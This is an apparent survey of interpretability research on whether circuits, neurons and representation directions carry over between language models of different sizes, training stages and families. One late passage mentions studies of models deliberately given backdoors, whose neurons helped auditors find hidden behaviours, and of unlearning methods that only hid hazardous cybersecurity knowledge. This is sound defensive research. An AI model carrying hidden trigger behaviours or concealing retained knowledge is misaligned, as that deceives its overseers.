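The middle two groups of heads mostly carry the object's place in the list, not its name or the box's letter. The team tested this by copying activity from a prompt that asked about the third box into a prompt that had different boxes and asked about the first. If the copied heads carry position, the model names the third object in the new list. About 70% of the heads in these two groups carried position by this test.

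The team then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. They replaced the output of each head outside this set with that head's average output and measured how much of each model's accuracy remained.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
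| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size got almost nothing right. In Goat and FLoat, the 72 heads alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B. But the last column overstates how complete the old circuit is. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the 72 heads account for only 6 or 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the circuit more than doubled in size but still used the same algorithm.

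To find out which step had improved, the team copied each group's output from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B running the same prompt. The value fetchers' output alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and the position transmitters' output also helped substantially. The copying worked without any translation, whereas Schiffman had to fit a translation to move an operator from one model family to another. Fine-tuning evidently left the base model's coordinate system largely intact. The evidence covers one task and three fine-tuned versions of one model, and the team left open whether the result is typical.

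### Reasoning training

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, or by distillation, which trains it to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to find out how much of a reasoning model's skill its base model already had.

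1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activity, averaged over each sentence of its working. This sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step.
2. For each kind, they trained a steering direction that pushes the base model toward that step.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they read the kind of step from the reasoning model's activity and steered the base model accordingly.

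They scored this hybrid by the share of the accuracy gap that it closed:

recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The three pairs with 32 billion parameters show the contrast on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
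| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Across three math tests and all model sizes, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the team steered only 5 to 12% of tokens. Steering toward a randomly chosen kind of step cut recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs tested, and steering in random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

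Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. They concede that the low figures for distilled models could instead come from a weakness in how they trained the directions. The hybrid needs the reasoning model running beside it to choose the steps, so the base model cannot reason this way on its own.

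A distilled model can still use representations already present in its base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B that made its distilled version backtrack, or drop one line of work and try another. The direction did not have this effect in the base model. A researcher who studied only the base model could have found the direction but would not have learned that it would later cause backtracking.

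*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits head by head and found more change. About two-thirds of the base model's heads stayed in the circuit after distillation, and many new ones joined. Reinforcement learning added few new heads. The evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is mixed. Disabling some of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem in 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling some raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues also contrasted the typical opening words of the two models' answers to find the circuits, so some of the new heads may relate to style.

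A circuit map from a base model is therefore a better guide to a descendant trained by reinforcement learning than to a distilled one. QwQ had both kinds of training, and its hybrid performed about as badly as the distilled models' hybrids.

### How models find the right item

Entity tracking depends on binding, which links items such as a person and a drink so that the model can use one to find the other. The circuit in Llama-7B binds items by position, and studies of short lists in other models had found the same mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists in nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

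They designed pairs of prompts in which different mechanisms predict different answers. The first prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The team copied the final token's activity from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer shows what that activity contained:

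- "Jam" means that it contained a position, since Ann comes second in the second prompt and jam is the second drink in the first.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, which the model looked up in the first prompt. The team calls this the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.

The pointer is necessary because, in "Tim loves tea", the activity for "Tim" cannot include anything about the later word "tea". So when the model is asked who loves tea, it cannot find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea".

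With 20 pairs in the list, position decided the answer near the beginning and end but only about 20% of the time in the middle, where it pointed vaguely to a neighborhood. The team described the mixture with a formula for the score of item i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out, and the w terms are their weights. N is a bell curve around i_P whose width σ varies with position, and square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In a Gemma-2 model with 2 billion parameters, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess.

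All nine models mixed the mechanisms in a similar way. The position-based account failed because researchers had extended it from short lists to long ones, and the failure had little to do with model size or family.

The number of pairs a model can hold varies by family. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured the number of pairs at which recall falls below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on one pair. In Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this number stayed between 3 and 6. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24, the most the test allowed, at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 16 before fine-tuning and after each of three stages of fine-tuning. These behavioral tests do not show which mechanism reached its limit. In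 a finer measurement on 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters, capacity rose with size and the training recipe had no clear effect, although only a few of those models were recent.

### The lookback mechanism

In the classic false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere, and someone else moves it while the character is away. Children must say where the character will look for it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simpler stories in which they could change one element at a time. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Nobody can see into either container.

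The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, because he did not see Carla fill the cup. The team worked out the method in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

1. **Labeling.** The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first".
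2. **Filing.** It copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they act as an address. The label of the drink itself is stored beside them.
3. **Binding lookback.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies their labels to the final token, where they act as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address on "beer" and brings back the drink's label, "first drink".
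4. **Answer lookback.** This label becomes a new pointer. A later head uses it to find the first drink and brings back the word "beer".

In a lookback, the model retrieves stored information by putting one copy of a label on it and another where it will need the information. The model therefore does not have to predict the question while processing the story.

The team tested each step on 80 story pairs by copying activity from one run into another. In the clearest test, which was of the last step, the original story's drinks were "beer" and then "coffee", and the answer was "coffee". The other story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. Copying the final token's activity after layer 56 from the other story's run into the original's changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the activity contained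 the word. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", which was the right answer to neither question. At those layers, the activity contained only "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

Similar tests found the labels on the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 and the addresses on the drinks in layers 33 to 38. Swapping the character and object labels changed the answer only if the team held the drinks' activity fixed. Otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, as the account predicts.

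The answer changes if the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", since Bob should then know about the coffee. The team found a third lookback for this case. The model attaches a label to the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of that label to retrieve information from the sentence. The team tested this by copying activity from a story in which the character could see the other. Copying it only at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23, and copying it only at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those layers, the team had to copy both, as they would expect while the model matches a pointer to an address. They suspect that the retrieved information is the label of the observed character, but they could not determine this from their two-character stories.

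### Smaller, larger and differently trained models

The team chose models that could do the task. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 15 models they tested, with and without a statement about who can see whom.

| Model | Without visibility statement | With visibility statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
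| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | 53% | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the two largest Llama models got above 80% on both. The copying experiments gave the same pattern in all three, although the team did not search for the exact subspaces in the Qwen model or the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Among models that succeed, the mechanism therefore holds across two families and a 29-fold range of size. What the other models do instead is unknown.

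*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used shorter prompts that smaller models could handle, in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When asked to complete "Carol thinks the cup is", three models with 7 billion parameters reliably answered "blue", while three with 3 billion did not. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer at least 98% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B.

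The team then looked for where the models distinguish belief from reality, using stories that state both ("Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red"). In each of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, one small subspace held the color and controlled answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief. A second subspace, at the end of the question, determined which of the two the model reported. Copying its contents from an unrelated story switched the answer between the believed and the true color every time. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero.

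Instruction tuning had different effects in different model families. Steele and colleagues compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model must infer from what a character saw. In the base models, a subspace found for one kind controlled the other at 74 to 97% of full strength. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the stated-belief subspace's control over inferred beliefs fell to 47%. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct showed no such imbalance between the two directions.

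### From templated stories to belief tracking

The lookback study shows that these models don't answer questions about such stories only from surface associations between words. But much of what it explains is entity tracking. Without the visibility statement, no character in the stories has a false belief, and a model can answer by finding who filled what. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives independent evidence that belief tracking and entity tracking overlap. In 13 models, researchers disabled the units that responded most to tests of reasoning about other minds, and for most sets of tests this damaged entity tracking the most.

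The evidence is thinner for the visibility step, which goes beyond binding. The prompt itself states that a character forms a belief only when they perform an action or can observe it. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, none of the three models consistently solved the version with visibility statements. Prakash and colleagues also repeated some tests on BigToM, a more varied set of stories with true and false beliefs. The effects in Llama-3-70B appeared in similar layers, but different subspaces held the labels. A subspace found on one set of stories may therefore not hold the labels on another, even within the same model.

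Small changes to a story can also break performance. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 passed it but failed altered versions in which the character would no longer be fooled, for instance because the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models now match people on many such tests, though simple changes can still cause them to fail. No one has traced a circuit through these altered stories, so it is unclear whether the lookbacks fail or never start.

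Results also depend on which models are tested. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 open-weight models stories in which an object moves while a character is present or absent. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The best model got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average across models was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

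Instruction tuning did not predict accuracy in that study, but it raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the lookback stories from 43% to 91%. The test format may explain the difference. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of two words at the end of a sentence, while the lookback prompts begin with six numbered instructions, and the correct answer is "unknown" when a character has no belief. Some of the gain on the lookback stories may come from following instructions better, with no change in how the model tracks beliefs.

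## Individual neurons in models of different sizes

The earlier sections mostly covered attention heads and subspaces. A transformer also has tens of thousands to millions of neurons. If the same neurons formed in every model, a researcher could label them in one open-weight model and reuse the labels in the others.

### How many neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in models that differ only in their random seed, the most favorable conditions for finding them. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five versions of GPT-2 medium, each with 98,304 neurons. For every neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

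With so many candidates, some neurons will match fairly well by chance. The team therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activity of all the neurons in a layer, which keeps most of the information but destroys the individual units. A neuron's score is the difference, averaged over the four other models:

excess(i) = average of [best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixed one]

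Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, scored above 0.5, the team's threshold for a universal neuron. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M and was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size cannot fully explain the differences.

The cutoff is also arbitrary, as they acknowledge. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran a similar test on five versions of GPT-2 small. Late in training, 5.7% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.5, 11.3% passed 0.4 and 2.4% passed 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one snapshot were still universal at a later one.

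Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Most were inactive on nearly all text and strongly active on one kind of input, such as medical writing or words that follow a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responded to that letter. Other neurons stood out for their effect on the model's prediction, including one that raised the probability of every number from 1700 to 2050, which usually refer to years.

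Neurons that raise the probability of a related set of words became common after the middle of the network, but neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them in the last layers. This pattern was the same in all five versions of GPT-2 medium and much the same in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, although the team did not match single neurons between small and large models. They concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behavior.

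### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* describes a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons.

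Two neurons can hold three features this way. Place the features at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, with the first neuron's activity as the horizontal axis and the second's as the vertical:

- feature 1 = (1, 0)
- feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only feature 1 is active, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a later neuron can ignore because it is negative. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. But the first neuron's activity changes with all three features, so a researcher who studies that neuron alone sees an odd mixture of them.

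Many such arrangements work about equally well, and two training runs can end up with different ones, which would explain why so few neurons recur between seeds. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to about 30 billion parameters and to different model families: Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and OPT, an older family from Meta. They paired models of similar size from different families and counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match. The number of shared neurons followed a power law:

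shared neurons = c · N^α

Here N is the number of neurons in the model, c is a constant that depends on the families, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, but they make up a 60% smaller fraction of the total. The method found very few matches in untrained networks, or when the two models' activity came from mismatched text.

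Shared neurons also became more selective with size, each affecting a smaller set of words, while the other neurons stayed unselective. In larger Pythia models, more of the shared neurons responded to code and mathematics. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B could pick out JavaScript functions from functions in several programming languages almost perfectly.

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by superposition. They assume that the r-th most important feature is worth r^(−β) to the model, with β above 1, and that a network has limited capacity for keeping features apart. When that capacity is allocated optimally, the most important features each get a neuron almost to themselves and the rest stay mixed together. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. Because the derivation assumes superposition, it is not independent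 evidence for it.

The count is not comparable to that of Gurnee and colleagues because the matching rule requires no minimum correlation. It also does not show how many of a small model's neurons reappear in a large one, because the models in each pair were similar in size.

### The dispute of October and November 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*.

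The best-known figure in the essay comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream h:

activity = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its pattern to the stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two signs, or poles, separately, and finds that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one main job each.

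Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these inputs unrelated. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how much weak activity a researcher includes and on what counts as one function.

The essay also describes versions of an image network that Cammarata trained over a 300-fold range of sizes and found broadly legible at every size. In the small versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular cars. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

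*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like DeepSeek-V3, this model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, the team kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

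They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by what caused them and what later components did with the output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents described each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the judgment easier. The results are also strongest for the extremes of a neuron's activity, where the team found most of its influence.

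*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

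The 90% figure concerns how many roles a pole has across many texts, whereas the 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes at one moment. A neuron could promote animals in one text and tax law in another without doing both at once. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in use for deciding whether a unit has one meaning, including coherent inputs, a short description and a single causal role. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

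*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. This supports using neurons as a unit of analysis, but it doesn't establish what each neuron means.

### Smaller shares, larger numbers

A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), objected that Goodfire's figures on sparsity came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they tested 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit, instead of fixing the number of neurons to keep.

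Seventeen of the models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons. In each of the four dense families, the number of neurons needed rose as the models grew, but their share of all neurons fell.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
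| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The two trends are compatible because the total grows faster than the share falls. In Gemma 3, the share dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest:

- smallest: 37.9% of about 37,000 neurons ≈ 14,000
- largest: 21.5% of about 1.3 million neurons ≈ 286,000

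The test may somewhat exaggerate the increase. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and a stricter limit.

The group also questioned how much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in mixture-of-experts models comes from the router. Neurons in an expert look selective when researchers examine only the tokens that the router sends there. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group did not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on the identity of the token. They did find that the model was less sparse than the headline figure. Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched, and with that expert included, its rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, the model needed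 12%.

These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function, because inneratom-ai counted neurons and did not interpret them. The group plans a separate study to test the 90% figure. A large model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token even if each neuron were easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap found something similar with single facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

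### From a small model's neurons to a large one's

A researcher used to small models might examine the 1,000 most active neurons for each token. That is about 7% of the neurons needed to stay within the loss limit in the smallest Gemma 3 model, but only about 0.35% in the largest. The most active neurons probably matter more than the average, so the list would capture more of the computation than these percentages suggest, but it would still miss far more in the large model. An explanation that names a handful of neurons needs a test of how much of the behavior they account for, and that test must be repeated in the large model even if the result in a small one was good.

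Neuron labels also carry over imperfectly between models. If Cammarata's account of image networks holds for language models, a small model's neuron for cars corresponds to several narrower neurons in a large model. If the trend that Dravid and colleagues found continues, then as models grow, a catalog made from one model will match more neurons in another, but a smaller proportion of them.

The evidence for closed models is indirect. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies can tell whether these techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to transfer. The router result is a reason for caution, since a change in architecture can alter how selective neurons appear to be.

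Fine-tuning seems to disturb neurons less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model and reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with the finding that the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B survived fine-tuning. The paper used models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw, such as a backdoor (a behavior that appears only after a particular trigger), and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors.

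They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A base model's neurons may therefore be a useful guide to its fine-tuned versions, but the training in these experiments had narrow goals. The long and varied training that turns a base model into a commercial assistant could change neurons more. Dravid and colleagues used only pretrained models and left the effect of this training on shared neurons to future work.

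## Directions for truth, sentiment and refusal carried between models

Few individual neurons recur even between models that differ only in their random seed, but two models can still arrange the same inputs in similar ways. If they do, a simple mathematical map might translate one model's activity, and the directions researchers have found in it, into the other's. Such directions can separate correct answers from incorrect ones or positive reviews from negative ones, or make a model refuse requests. Researchers normally find these directions separately in each model, usually from labeled examples. In 2026, several teams tested whether they could transfer a direction found in one model to others.

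### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that models should be similar enough for directions to carry over between them. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different media, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Training data correspond to the shadows, and networks gradually recover the reality that casts them.

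Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. A model that must handle many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its data than one that handles only a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these. Networks also favor simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to favor them more strongly.

They also work through an idealized case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. If it learns perfectly, its representations f of observations a and b satisfy

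f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If umbrellas and rain occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is about 2.1. A network that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions would then learn the same similarities, provided that each event has exactly one picture and one caption. Real media do not work this way, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A picture can hardly convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech."

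For evidence, they used images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, a vision model picks out the k most similar images, and for its caption, a language model picks out the k most similar captions. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of image-caption pairs, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbors of pair i in the two models. If an image of a lighthouse and its caption share three of ten neighbors, that pair scores 0.3. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbors with vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

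### What the similarity scores measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers compute similarity. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is roughly a correlation between two tables, one for each model, that list how similarly the model represents each pair of inputs. When a model's activity has many dimensions and the test has few inputs, even unrelated representations score above zero, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

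To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the best score many times. They then took the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, τ, as the new zero:

calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

The correction lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17 if shuffled data often reach 0.4, but leaves it close to 0.5 if they rarely exceed 0.02. After this correction, the correlation between linear CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

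In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the neighbor evidence. They searched for neighbors in collections of up to 15 million items instead of 1,024. In a small collection, a car photo and its caption may have the same nearest neighbor simply because it is another car. In a large one, the photo's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the caption's is about the same make of car. With ten neighbors, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between models for the same medium stayed stable, and the overlap between media also held up when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection. They take this as evidence that image and text models share broad categories but not fine detail.

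Barez and colleagues cite these two studies when they call the evidence for strong universality fragile. Later researchers dispute how to interpret them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbor overlap compares nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all items and depends on distances. To separate these two differences, they built a measure that covers all items but ignores exact distances. It compares the shortest networks of links that join all the items in each model. Agreement on these links grew with model ability even after calibration. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement weakened and the growth flattened.

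Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply to all three critiques. About 88% of the links that You and colleagues counted as shared join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. The collapse that Koepke's team saw is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbors in a larger collection cover a smaller region. Calibrating the best match over all layers can also remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, using the original study's preprocessing, the trend kept its sign. They therefore consider it unresolved whether models converge on overall geometry.

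Most of this dispute concerns images and text. Carrying a direction from one language model to another only requires those two models to be alike, and language models resemble each other much more than image and text models do. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared 136 pairs of language models on the same prompts. At the middle layer, linear CKA averaged 0.84, against 0.01 for shuffled prompts, and models shared 37% of each prompt's ten nearest neighbors. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families (CKA of 0.87 against 0.82).

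*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits not only the Platonic representation hypothesis but also the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself. The weaker claim would be enough for a direction to carry over from one model to another.

### Features in common

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison because their features can be matched one by one. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most closely. They discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner.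 This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

The team then tested whether the paired features were also arranged similarly in the two models. SVCCA finds the best-matching combinations of directions in two spaces and averages their correlations. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, still far above the 0.0004 for random pairings. This fits the pattern for images and text, where exact distances agreed less than looser relations did.

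Groups of features about one topic sometimes matched more closely. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, features for emotions scored 0.83 and features for countries 0.72. Between two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each, features for countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than random pairing. These results cover only the minority of features that survived filtering. Some of the excluded features may represent things that only one model distinguishes, and others may have no match because autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data.

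Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, shares a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model does. This suggests that larger models represent meaning in a less language-specific way. However, the study compares languages within each model, so it does not show that the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku match those of the smaller model or of any open one.

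A more recent approach trains one set of features for several models instead of matching separate sets afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but during training all four must use the same features for the same passage. The shared features explained 96.6% as much of the models' activity as separate autoencoders did. Feature activity correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as it did when features were trained separately and matched afterwards.

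Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards one model's features for reconstructing another model's activity. But half the time during training, only one model chose the features, so that each would learn to choose them without the other models. The correlations held when each model did so. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared set of features can be learned for the models they tested.

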